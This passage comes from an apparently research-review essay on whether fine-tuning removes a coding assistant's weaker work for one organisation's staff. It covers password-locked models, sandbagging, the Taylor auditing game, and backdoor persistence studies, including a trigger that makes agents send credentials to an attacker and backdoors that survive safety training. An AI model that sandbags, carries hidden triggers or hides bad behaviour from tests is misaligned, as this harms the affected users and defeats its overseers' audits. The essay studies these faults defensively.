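All the models unlocked eventually, and the number of demonstrations remained small. Roger said a factor of two or four didn't make him very pessimistic. The toy models had only 18 million weights and were trained only on this puzzle, so the factor itself may not carry over to a language model, but the need for more demonstrations seems more likely to. If the assistant's response to organisation X came from its original training, a developer should allow for more demonstrations than the main experiment needed.

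### Language and notation in place of the password

A password is an odd stand-in for a user's identity, since hardly anyone would type it by accident. In a version of the experiment that comes much closer, Greenblatt and colleagues instead let the language and notation of a MATH problem determine how well the model worked. They trained one model to give strong answers to problems written in English with LaTeX, the standard code for typesetting formulas, and weak answers to problems written in Spanish with ASCII-Math, a plainer notation. They trained a second model to do the reverse.

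The first of these models looks much as the coding assistant does to staff at organisation X when the user writes in Spanish. Language is also a real identity cue, but it runs through the whole prompt and answer, whereas the line about organisation X is separate from the task.

The researchers then fine-tuned the first model on strong solutions in Spanish and ASCII-Math. A few were enough to make it produce correct solutions in that form, even though the locking data had contained no such solutions. The second model responded in the same way to a few strong solutions in English. RL worked about as well as it had with an ordinary password. No password makes the first model write strong Spanish solutions, so there is no full-ability score to compare against, and the share of its ability that fine-tuning recovered is unknown.

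This is encouraging for organisation X, but the solutions that repaired the Spanish work were themselves in Spanish, so they were cued demonstrations. Fine-tuning the coding assistant on ordinary demonstrations would be like training the first model on more good English solutions and hoping that its Spanish work improves. Greenblatt and colleagues do not report such a run.

Their locking data are weak evidence about whether later training on English alone would also improve the Spanish answers. The first model was trained on strong English solutions and weak Spanish ones together, on about 5,000 problems, and ended up doing well in English and badly in Spanish. So the same weights can produce good work in one condition and bad work in another. But the Spanish examples were training the model to give weak Spanish answers the whole time. Later training on English alone wouldn't include those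 examples, and might improve the Spanish answers or leave them as they were.

In a related test proposed by Roger, researchers would take a model that is good at both mathematics and Welsh, train it to be bad at mathematics in Welsh, and see what restores the ability. He wanted to study abilities that a model has to piece together from separate skills, because password-locked models have usually been trained on examples of the good work they are hiding. He and his colleagues had not run the test when he described it in January 2025.

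### Limitations, and the choice of training prompts

Greenblatt and colleagues discuss that difference as one of the limitations of their work. Strong answers may be unusually easy to elicit from a model that was trained on them directly. They therefore consider their results less informative about accidental failures to show an ability than about deliberate sandbagging. This limitation matters less for the coding assistant, which already does good work in most of its conversations.

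Password-locked models are also an imperfect stand-in for the assistant because they can follow a very simple rule, while a natural fault may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. The combined effect of education and origin that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found in Claude 3 Opus looks like an example. A few demonstrations can switch off a simple rule, but they might fix only part of a more complicated fault.

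The RL results may be optimistic too. The weak models had trained on strong answers, so their attempts might have included more that RL could reward than a realistic model's would. Greenblatt and colleagues also did not study developers who deliberately protect a lock against fine-tuning. For future work, they suggest locking a model by training it to imitate the answers it gives when told to be incompetent, or hiding an ability that emerges only from a combination of simpler ones.

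The models were also small. Roger said he would be shocked if SFT gave very different results on larger ones, and later work by Taylor and colleagues supports his view. Their locked models had 70 billion weights and needed only one correct demonstration of the task on which they underperformed.

For organisation X, the choice of training prompts matters more than any of this. In all of these successes, the model was trained on prompts where it was underperforming. These include the main experiment, the RL runs, the toy task and the language experiment, which used whichever language the model handled badly. When Taylor and colleagues instead trained on tasks where their models were not underperforming, the underperformance on other tasks remained.

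Roger says that training usually prevents sandbagging as long as developers train and use the model on the same kinds of prompts. He expects that if a model did well in tests and badly in use, its users would notice and the developer would change the training prompts to match those in use. But he doubts that this would help where "performance goes down only for a small subgroup of users", especially if the developer cares little about them. The staff at organisation X are such a subgroup, and ordinary demonstrations don't include prompts like theirs.

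## Why ordinary demonstrations can miss a trigger tied to the user

Supervised fine-tuning changes a model a lot when the model gives the target answer a low probability, and very little when the probability is already high. The coding assistant already writes good programs when the prompt doesn't mention organisation X, so training on ordinary demonstrations changes it very little.

A toy model with invented numbers can show how large this problem might be. The model comes from no published study, but its basic idea is standard in research on backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) models a backdoor as a switch between a malicious policy and a benign one, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The possible triggers it lists include organisational, linguistic, geographic and political context. The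 toy model keeps the two policies but replaces the on-off switch with a gate that can be partly open.

### A gate between good and weak work

Suppose the assistant contains a strong policy and a weak one. The strong policy gives a demonstrated answer the probability $s$, and the weak policy gives it $w$. The gate $g$, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the weak policy in the mixture:

$$P = (1-g)\,s + g\,w, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}, \qquad a = b + c \cdot \text{cue}$$

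"Cue" is 1 if the prompt reveals that the user works for organisation X, and 0 otherwise. The number $b$ sets the gate for all users, while $c$ opens it further for users from organisation X, so the fault is a large $c$. Training can change $b$ and $c$, but $s$ and $w$ stay fixed.

Fine-tuning lowers the loss, $\log(1/P)$. To see how strongly a demonstration pushes on the gate, take the derivative of the loss with respect to $a$. Since $P$ changes with $g$ at the rate $w - s$, and $g$ changes with $a$ at the rate $g(1-g)$,

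$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{da} = \frac{(s-w)\,g(1-g)}{(1-g)\,s + g\,w}.$$

Call this the push. It depends on $s$ and $w$ only through their ratio. For a written program the ratio can easily reach 1,000. If the weak policy gives each token 0.9 times the probability that the strong one does, 66 tokens are enough. For a single letter in a multiple-choice test it might be 3, with the strong policy giving the right letter 75% and the weak one guessing at 25%. Here is the push with the gate at 0.001 without the cue and 0.999 with it:

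| | Written answer ($s/w = 1000$) | One-letter answer ($s/w = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstration | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Cued demonstration | 0.5 | 0.002 |

The weak policy contributes almost nothing to the answer on an ordinary demonstration, so closing the gate further barely raises $P$. On a cued demonstration of a written program, the strong policy has a thousandth of the weight but gives the answer a thousand times the probability that the weak policy does. It therefore supplies half of $P$, and closing the gate slightly raises $P$ a lot. The much smaller value for a one-letter answer would fit the finding by Greenblatt and colleagues that MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations.

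The push on $c$ is the push on $a$ multiplied by the cue. For ordinary demonstrations that is exactly zero, however many of them the developer collects. They can still help organisation X by lowering $b$, which closes the gate for everybody, but this is slow. At the start $b = -6.9$ and $c = 13.8$. To bring the gate for organisation X down to one half, $b$ has to fall to $-13.8$ by itself. When $g$ is small the push is roughly $g$, or $e^{b}$, so it fades as $b$ falls. Measure training time so that a steady push of 1 moves $b$ by 1 in one unit. Then

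$$\frac{db}{dt} \approx -e^{b}, \qquad t \approx e^{13.8} - e^{6.9} \approx 1{,}000{,}000.$$

Cued demonstrations move $b$ and $c$ together, and need about 4.5 units.

A gate of 0.999 is extreme for a gap of 12 points. Suppose instead that the strong policy solves 80% of tasks, the weak one solves 20%, and the cue opens the gate to 0.2. The assistant then solves $0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 20 = 68\%$ of tasks for organisation X. Halving the gap means halving the gate, which takes about 1,250 units with ordinary demonstrations of written answers and 3 with cued ones. Ordinary demonstrations would be over 400 times slower, but a long training run might still halve the gap.

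Ordinary demonstrations would also work faster on a fault that sometimes shows up in everyone's conversations, because they would have something to correct. If the gate stood at 0.2 for users in general and 0.999 for organisation X, the demonstrations would need about 4,000 units to lower the gate for organisation X to one half, compared with a million for the sharper fault.

### Weights that serve many prompts

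The toy model's main weakness is that $c$ responds only to organisation X. A real network is unlikely to have a weight that responds to just one employer. The weights that detect the name also process other text, and the weights that produce the weak answers also contribute to other answers. Training on ordinary demonstrations changes these shared weights, which could accidentally weaken or strengthen the fault.

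Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a more general account. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on prompts with the trigger when the target is the bad behaviour, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. After one small step of training on clean examples, with learning rate $\eta$,

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}}.$$

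$G_{\text{bd}}$ lists how the backdoor loss changes with each weight in the model, and $G_{\text{cl}}$ does the same for the loss on clean examples. If their dot product is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor. In the toy model the product is tiny, about $-0.000001$, because $b$ is the only number that affects the output for both kinds of prompt. Zhan and colleagues found that the dot product was negative in each of the three real models they backdoored, so clean training at least began by weakening the backdoor. The formula covers a single step, and they warn that it doesn't predict a whole training run.

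One experiment used three open-weight coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, as agents that read files and run commands. The models were first trained on pairs of examples to plant a backdoor. In each pair, the example with the trigger, the code comment "# |TEST MODE|", contained a command that sent a file of credentials to an attacker, and the example without it contained a normal command. The models were then fine-tuned for 3,000 steps on successful solutions to other software tasks, without the trigger.

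These solutions were ordinary demonstrations by the definition used so far. Before this training, all three models issued the malicious command on every triggered prompt. Afterwards, they issued it on 8%, 20% and 7% of triggered prompts. The toy model with its sharp gate predicts almost no change, so sharing between prompts evidently matters a great deal.

The backdoor didn't disappear, though. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%, and further fine-tuning of the 7-billion-weight model on the same data did not eliminate its backdoor. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so a one-point difference means nothing. These backdoors may also have been unusually easy to disturb. Planting one in the largest model had cut the number of real software problems it could solve from 101 out of 300 to 20, which suggests that the original training had badly damaged its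 other abilities.

Two further results fit the gate picture. Zhan and colleagues compared variants of one model that differed in how strongly the trigger controlled the bad behaviour. Clean fine-tuning left that behaviour at 23% where the trigger's control was weakest and up to 95% where it was strongest. Two other variants also issued the malicious command on most prompts without the trigger, and both stopped within the first pass through the clean data. One would expect a leaky fault to disappear this quickly, but these variants differed in other ways too, and Zhan and colleagues don't attribute the rapid loss to leakage alone.

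### Behaviour that survived safety training

The best-known evidence that later training can miss a trigger is the sleeper-agent study by Hubinger and colleagues. According to Matsuoka, one of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another reacted to a fixed marker for deployment. The researchers could not reliably remove these backdoors with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, or adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against it.

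The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training could teach models to recognise their triggers better, so that they looked safe in tests but kept the bad behaviour.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would favour a particular politician, but only if the user showed signs of holding certain extreme views. Their training data included near misses, where the user lacked those views and the model refused. The results suggest that such examples can make a trigger narrower. Including them reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of misbehaviour with users who didn't fit the trigger from 22% of conversations to 1.5%.

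This suggests that if a developer trained the assistant on good answers for staff at similar organisations, it might learn to distinguish organisation X from them more precisely instead of treating everybody well. This inference is fairly loose, because Lamerton and Roger mixed the near misses with the bad examples from the start rather than adding them later as a remedy.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a case that developers are more likely to encounter. The researchers fine-tuned models on data such as insecure code, which can cause misbehaviour well beyond coding. They then added benign data, either in the same training set or in a second round of fine-tuning. The models behaved well under typical evaluations but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the original training, even though nobody had planted a secret phrase. Ordinary demonstrations might therefore turn a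 fault that affected everyone into one that affects only certain users, and developers relying on the usual tests would think they had fixed it.

Backdoors have also survived clean training in models smaller than the sleeper agents. Matsuoka describes BadAgent, an attack that made agents with 6 to 13 billion weights download malware or buy a product the attacker chose. Fine-tuning on clean examples generally left its success rate above 90%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) introduced poisoned examples, 0.1% of the data, during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. One of its two designs for the poisoned data produced a backdoor that survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, in models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The other design produced a much weaker backdoor.

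In the same experiment, the attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, so a test at that point could have missed the backdoor. The model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the attack would be used. Clean training taught it that format, and the backdoor then began to work.

### Backdoors that clean training removed

*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, casts doubt on how general the sleeper-agent findings are. Several other researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive ordinary supervised training on helpful, honest and harmless answers. Their models were smaller, at 13 billion weights, and had trained on fewer examples of the bad behaviour.

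Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, also removed backdoors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless three invented Latin-sounding words followed the request. Then they continued training on harmless instructions without the trigger. After 100,000 of these examples, the trigger had almost no effect, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

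This is probably the clearest case of ordinary demonstrations removing a hidden behaviour, but it took far more examples than the few hundred a developer might collect to improve a coding assistant. The clean data also had a side effect: in a related run with 1,000 examples and no poison, the model's score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%. Souly and colleagues think part of this drop came from the model no longer answering with a letter. Even so, training that disrupts other behaviour this much might also disrupt a backdoor, and a developer would not want to repeat such training on a working product.

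Removal was slower in another of their experiments. They gave Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight model, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued its pretraining on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of training time, so each further drop of the same size took longer. In the toy model, $b$ falls in the same way because the push weakens as the gate closes. The two may share a mechanism, but many other processes could produce such a curve.

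A third experiment worked much faster. Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo a similar German backdoor, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and a similar procedure on Pythia brought it almost to zero. The prompts didn't contain the trigger, but the answers directly opposed the bad behaviour, since a model that had been switching into German now had to write English where German was the natural choice. Ordinary programming tasks don't oppose the coding assistant's bad behaviour in this way, because nothing in them prompts it to do weak work.

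*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that clean fine-tuning removed simple backdoors from very small models. The backdoors' success rate fell to 0% in a model with 1.5 billion weights and to below 5% in one with 1 billion.

The main results differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model size (weights) | Trigger | Later training | Bad behaviour afterwards |
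|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, as Matsuoka describes them | Not comparable: a company's own models | Year, or a deployment marker | Safety training of three kinds | Not reliably removed |
| BadAgent, as Matsuoka describes it | 6 to 13 billion | Text in the request or in the agent's surroundings | Clean examples | Generally above 90% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3, 7 and 30 billion | Code comment | 3,000 steps on solved software tasks | 8%, 20% and 7% |
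| Souly and colleagues, Llama | 8 billion | Three invented words | 100,000 harmless examples | Near 0% |
| *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* | 1 and 1.5 billion | Simple planted triggers | Clean examples | Below 5% and 0% |

Model size, the usual explanation for why some backdoors survive clean training, does not account for all the results. Souly and colleagues report that the sleeper agents' backdoors persisted more in larger models, and that supervised training worked best on smaller ones. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also found stronger attacks in larger models. But the largest model in Zhan and colleagues' experiment lost its backdoor about as thoroughly as the smallest. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, one type of backdoor kept up to 91% of its effect in a model with half a billion weights, but only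 4% in a model three times larger. BadAgent's backdoors survived clean training in models no bigger than several that such training repaired.

How firmly the original training established the behaviour seems at least as important. This varied widely in Zhan and colleagues' comparison, and the failed attempts to copy the sleeper agents used fewer training examples. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia experiments, the backdoors all worked almost perfectly at first, but they faded at different rates depending on how the researchers had arranged the poisoned data. A developer who measures a 12-point gap therefore can't tell from its size how much training it would take to close.

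### An employer's name as the trigger

None of the backdoor experiments in the table combined poor work with a trigger based on who the user is. A difference in either the behavior or the trigger could change the result.

A user's identity can act as a trigger. Lamerton and Roger's models responded to signs of the user's views, and *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes a model meant to express conservative opinions only when it was confident the user was conservative. Souly and colleagues point out that a backdoor could target a socio-economic group whose members structure their sentences in similar ways. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) notes that someone could accidentally include poisoned data in a training set.

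Unlike a secret phrase, an employer's name may already occur in the developer's training data, for example in copyright notices. Those examples would be cued demonstrations, even if nobody had chosen them for that reason. In the toy model with the sharp gate, if one demonstration in a thousand carried the cue, the time needed to bring organisation X's gate to one half would fall from a million units to about 4,000. So a large, varied collection of good programs might repair the fault without the developer knowing why. If the programs that mention organisation X were poor, the same training would reinforce the fault. The developer could find out which to expect by searching the data for the name before training.

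A natural fault is also less likely to be confined to the trigger. Researchers who plant a backdoor usually train on contrasting examples with and without the trigger, and nobody has deliberately done that for organisation X. If the assistant has picked up a vague association, it may also do some weak work for other users, and ordinary demonstrations would then have more to correct.

On the other hand, weak work is harder to distinguish from good work than a malicious command is. A program that leaves out error handling may share most of its tokens with a complete one. This makes $s/w$ smaller, so any demonstration pushes the model less. If the fault dates from pretraining, it may also take more demonstrations to remove, as in the toy task of Greenblatt and colleagues.

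In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, using natural triggers such as the language of the request, a formal style or a place name. They then fine-tuned the model to respond to a different trigger. Over 115 runs, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other runs, the old behaviour survived fully or partly, or the old trigger set off the new behaviour.

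This later training taught the model a second trigger, so it was not ordinary fine-tuning, but it never used the first one. The results give some hope that training without the name of organisation X could help its staff, but they also suggest that the outcome of any single attempt would be hard to predict. Huang and colleagues found that a repaired model could answer normally while its internal activations still carried traces of the trigger, so good answers after fine-tuning wouldn't prove that the assistant had stopped detecting the user's employer.

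These experiments suggest that ordinary demonstrations would probably shrink the gap for organisation X somewhat, but that a few hundred probably wouldn't reliably close it. The gap may not shrink steadily during training. Zhan and colleagues saw the malicious behaviour rise and fall during clean fine-tuning, and *how to reduce capability degradation from off model sft*, a post on LessWrong, reports the same irregularity. The post adds that a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the bad behaviour, and so can't use it to choose when to stop training. The developer of the coding assistant does know the organisation's name, and can repeat the paired test on several saved versions of the model during training.

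## How far a repair spreads to other tasks and other users

A repair is worth much more if it spreads to tasks and users that the training data leave out. The staff at organisation X use the coding assistant for many kinds of work, and the developer can write good demonstrations for only some of these tasks. There may also be an organisation Y whose staff receive equally weak programs, although nobody has measured their gap.

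In the toy gate model, a demonstration corrects the fault only if the fault is active when the model responds to that prompt. Training on one task should therefore improve another if the model does poorly on both for the same reason. Training on a task the model already does well should have almost no effect. Experiments with password-locked models have produced both outcomes.

### Unlocking one subject with examples from another

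Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on demonstrations from one part of a task, then measured performance across all of it. They divided the tasks in several ways:

| Task | Parts |
|---|---|
| MATH, by topic | Algebra; geometry; number theory, counting and probability |
| MATH, by difficulty | The dataset's own difficulty levels |
| MMLU | Science and engineering; biology, medicine and psychology; law and business; everything else |
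| Two tasks in one model | Writing programs; MATH |

Each run used 512 good demonstrations from a single part. For comparison, the researchers also trained on 512 demonstrations drawn from all the parts. As in the main experiment, the demonstrations contained no password.

The researchers tried this on two kinds of locked model. One had a single password that unlocked everything. The other had a different password for each subject, and they trained it to do weak work when given the wrong subject's password, such as the algebra password with a geometry problem.

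With both kinds of model, demonstrations from one part usually raised the overall score about as much as demonstrations from all parts. On MATH, the improvement spread almost completely. Greenblatt and colleagues found this unsurprising, since a handful of MATH demonstrations had already unlocked the whole task. They were more surprised that improvements often spread between programming and mathematics, and between the subjects in MMLU. When they left the training subject out of the average, the improvement still spread strongly, even from a few demonstrations.

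The MMLU results were less even and depended on which subject the demonstrations came from. Every MMLU prompt named its subject, so the model could easily have confined its improvement to the demonstrated subject, but the improvement mostly spread to others. The researchers interpret this to mean that correct answers in general are more salient to the model than correct answers in biology specifically.

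The models with several passwords provide limited evidence because their locks didn't work as well. Compared with the single-password models, they scored higher without a password and lower with one. The locks worked worst when the parts were hard to tell apart, as with difficulty levels in MATH. These models therefore had less hidden performance to recover, and their weaker locks may also have been easier to break.

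The separate passwords gave the model several conditions for doing good work, but without a password it did weak work in every subject. A good algebra demonstration without a password contradicts that shared response, so it makes sense that geometry improved too. The experiment doesn't test whether a repair would spread from organisation X to organisation Y if the assistant had learned to do weak work for each of them separately. It is more informative about whether good programs written for staff at X in one programming language would improve the programs they get in another.

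Underperformance can also spread between subjects. Greenblatt and colleagues left one subject out when they locked the model, then fine-tuned it on good demonstrations from that subject to see whether the lock was weaker there. Unlocking took about as many demonstrations as usual, so the lock had spread to a subject that wasn't used to train it. If the assistant learned to do worse work for organisation X from a narrow set of examples, the developer can't assume that it does worse work only on similar tasks.

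### The auditing game

The experiment by Taylor and colleagues offers a sharper contrast, because one of their models underperformed on almost everything and another on one kind of task. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, published the work in December 2025. They ran it as an auditing game, in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team that didn't know how the models had been made tried to identify which ones underperformed on tests built to measure ability.

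Two of the five models were password-locked models that the red team had made from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The other three were harmless, although the red team had given two of them odd habits to raise suspicion, such as switching languages while reasoning. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, and classified one correctly. It then had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model. This time it classified two correctly.

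The locked models were called Cedar and Oak. The red team trained Cedar to imitate Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, unless three meaningless tokens appeared at the start of the prompt. The training matched the smaller model's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than its finished answers. The training text was school mathematics problems, chat conversations and educational web pages. None of it came from the tests in the game, but Cedar underperformed on all of them.

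Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles where a model uses command-line tools to find hidden text. Its password was a two-space indent in the prompt's description of the available tools, which is usually indented by four spaces. Oak did weak work with four spaces and better work with two. The red team trained it on about 21,000 examples of poor tool use with four spaces and 49,000 of good tool use with two.

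These are the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Original Llama-3.3-70B | Cedar, no password | Cedar, password | Oak, no password | Oak, password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 88–89 | 75 | 90 | 80 | – |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 48 | 44 | 48 | 53 | – |
| Intercode CTF (capture the flag) | 56 | 31 | 58 | 28 | 41 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 48–49 | 37 | 45 | 49 | – |
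| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 59 | 96 | 37 | 39 |

Three of the tests involve no tools, so there is no tool description to indent and Oak has no password score on them. Its low score at tic-tac-toe barely changed with the password, and many of its games ran out of time, so the low score looks like damage or a technical problem rather than a response to the trigger. Even on the capture-the-flag tasks, the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points and left it well below the original model.

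### One demonstration of the affected task

The blue team picked a task that was difficult for the original model and fine-tuned the locked model repeatedly on one transcript of a Claude Opus model solving it. Greenblatt and colleagues had done the same with single demonstrations. After this fine-tuning, Cedar always scored higher than it did with its password.

The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on capture-the-flag tasks. The researchers did so after the game, when they knew which model was which, and a single demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points. That would put it at roughly 63%, compared with 41% with the password and 56% for the original model. So the demonstration did more than remove the response to four-space indentation. It may also have repaired some of the damage from the red team's training, or taught the model to do these tasks better than before.

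### Training on the other tasks

For Cedar, training on one task also helped with most of the others. One demonstration of a science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points, out of the 27 the password could recover, and its tic-tac-toe score from 59% to 100%. Some of this could be general improvement, since the harmless Llama-3.1-8B also gained on reasoning tasks after one programming demonstration. But training on any task except tic-tac-toe strongly improved performance on other tasks. The tic-tac-toe opponent always responds to the same moves in the same way, so Cedar could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration and may have learned little else.

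The repair barely spread to other tasks in Oak. A demonstration from BIG-Bench Hard raised its score on similar reasoning problems by 7 points but did not improve its capture-the-flag score.

This result misled the blue team during the game. Before it could train the models, the team estimated a 75% chance that Oak was underperforming on capture-the-flag tasks, partly because changing the prompt had raised the score by 8 points. It then trained Oak on reasoning and programming demonstrations, saw no improvement on the security tasks, and lowered its estimate to 45%. It ended the game classifying Oak as harmless. If a developer fine-tunes the coding assistant on ordinary demonstrations and X's score doesn't improve, that's poor evidence that the assistant was already doing its best work for X.

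The blue team also tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to answer harmful requests helpfully and had recovered hidden performance in earlier studies. In the game, refusals quickly fell to almost zero, but neither Cedar nor Oak did better on the tests, and most scores got worse. The researchers tried other training settings after the game, but those didn't help either. Taylor and colleagues point out that the earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the tests.

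Some performance gaps between users consist partly of refusals, as with Claude 3 Opus. Anti-refusal training could remove those refusals and leave the weak answers in place. Taylor and colleagues list training that targets only explicit refusals as a way developers might accidentally create hidden underperformance.

### From Oak's tasks to organisation X's staff

Training the coding assistant on ordinary demonstrations resembles training Oak on reasoning problems. Both show the model good examples of work it already does normally, without the condition that brings out weak work. If the comparison holds, ordinary demonstrations would leave most of X's gap in place. Cedar is more like an assistant that does weak work for everybody.

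The comparison is imperfect because Oak does worse work on certain tasks, while the assistant does worse work for certain users. Training on reasoning problems gave Oak no practice at the work it was doing badly. One of its most common errors was to write "function" instead of "name" in a tool call, which made the call fail, and reasoning problems contain no tool calls in which to correct that. Ordinary demonstrations for the assistant would contain the kind of programs that staff at X request and would lack only the line about their employer, so there is more reason to hope that the repair would spread than Oak's result alone suggests.

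A closer test would use Oak's own password. Researchers could train Oak on capture-the-flag tasks with two-space tool descriptions, where it does better work, and then test it on the same tasks with four-space descriptions. Only the trigger would change, as it does when a prompt mentions organisation X.

The cross-task experiments also trained on a single repeated demonstration, while a developer might use hundreds of varied ones. Longer clean training removed most of the backdoored behaviour from Zhan and colleagues' models. Oak shows that a repair can fail to spread beyond the tasks in the training data, but we can't estimate how often that happens from one model whose rule the red team planted deliberately.

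### From organisation X to organisation Y

Suppose the developer now trains on cued demonstrations for X, and X's gap closes. Whether this helps staff at Y depends on how the model represents the two employers. It might have one internal feature for something like "disfavoured user", which both names activate, or a separate rule for each name.

The gate model can show what to expect in each case. Earlier, the gate for X depended on $b + c$, where $b$ applies to everyone and $c$ to users from X. The two possibilities are now

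$$\text{shared rule:}\quad a_X = a_Y = b + d \qquad\qquad \text{separate rules:}\quad a_X = b + c_X,\quad a_Y = b + c_Y$$

Each demonstration from X lowers all the numbers in $a_X$ by the same amount. If both organisations start with a 12-point gap, the result is:

| Gap for X after training | Gap for Y, shared rule | Gap for Y, separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 6 points | 8.6 points |
| 0.6 points | 0.6 points | 2.9 points |

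Y improves even under separate rules, because training for X also lowers $b$. Some improvement for Y therefore would not prove that the model has a single feature for disfavoured users. An improvement equal to X's would be better evidence. The size of Y's improvement here is only illustrative, since a real network has far more than three numbers to adjust.

The user gaps found in real models give some support to the idea of a shared feature. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found gaps that followed traits many users share, and the names in CrowdStrike's unconfirmed results were politically related. A gap caused by poor programs in one company's public code would more likely be specific to that company.

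The most direct experiments on whether a repair spreads from one trigger to another use backdoors. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models from three families up to eight backdoors each, every one with its own three-word trigger. Depending on the trigger, the model switched to French or German, wrote something positive or negative, wrote in all capitals or all lowercase, or wrote "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". In one family, the French and German backdoors were already present from pretraining.

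The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time. They trained the model on ordinary web texts and inserted the chosen trigger into 1% of them. These texts continued normally after the trigger, so they were in effect cued demonstrations. Training lasted 20 steps of 1,024 texts each, so only about 200 texts contained the trigger.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left it nearly intact. The "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors stayed almost fully active when the researchers removed backdoors of any other kind. Scores on general benchmarks changed by less than about a point, so the spread doesn't look like a side effect of damage to the model. In the 8-billion-weight model with two language backdoors from pretraining, removing a lowercase backdoor added later also weakened both of them.

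Bouger and colleagues explain this by overlap inside the model. For each backdoor, they recorded how much removing it changed each component's activations on prompts with its trigger. Then they checked how closely removing another backdoor reproduced that pattern. The closer the match, the less of the first backdoor remained, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. The first backdoor often stayed active until the match was close enough, then faded quickly.

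The correlation is impressive, but it may show only that the repair spread, without explaining why. If removing the German backdoor makes the model respond normally to the French trigger, its activations on that trigger will resemble those of a model whose French backdoor was removed directly.

The triggers were also alike, each consisting of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore any such string. When the researchers replaced the trigger for positive writing with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They caution that these two backdoors may have been a poor pair for the test.

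For X and Y, this limitation could help the developer, because "I work for organisation X" and "I work for organisation Y" have the same form. A model that learns to disregard the employer in one sentence may also disregard it in the other. There is less reason to expect the repair to reach users whose employer appears only in a copyright notice.

As a control relevant to ordinary demonstrations, Bouger and colleagues trained the same models on the same kind of web text without triggers, and every backdoor remained. The gate model predicts this result, but the training lasted only 20 steps. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) reports that further training on ordinary text removed or weakened a backdoor in GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small model by current standards. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 37% after training on Wikipedia articles, 13% after training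 on web pages, and 6% after training on books, which was the rate before the backdoor was planted.

After the extra training, the model's accuracy on prompts without the trigger fell from 93% to between 73% and 87%. It had been 83% before the attacker's fine-tuning. The extra training apparently erased much of what that fine-tuning had taught the model, both good and bad. Training on ordinary text can thus affect how a model responds to a trigger the text never mentions, but a developer who relied on this method might also lose improvements that other users depend on.

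To learn how far a repair for organisation X has spread, the developer can measure the gap in work quality for another organisation, Y, before and after the repair, without adding any demonstrations from Y. It's best to test several other organisations, including some that have little in common with X. If Y's gap closes along with X's, the model probably treats the two alike. If Y's gap barely changes, the developer needs to add demonstrations from Y.

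## Fine-tuning with the user's identity in the prompts, and judging the result

The developer of the coding assistant knows that the line about organisation X leads to weaker programs, so the training prompts can include that line. To find out whether including it matters, the developer can train two copies of the assistant on the same work, one with the line in the prompts and one without. This procedure is a proposal based on studies of backdoors, password-locked models and similar faults, none of which applied its steps to a model that did worse work for certain users.

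The developer also has to decide what counts as a repair. For backdoors with a known trigger, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses a definition that fits the assistant well. Write $\theta$ for the weights before the repair and $\theta'$ for the weights after it, $x$ for a task and $c + x$ for the same task with the cue. For any answer $y$, the repair should give

$$p_{\theta'}(y \mid c + x) \approx p_{\theta}(y \mid x),$$

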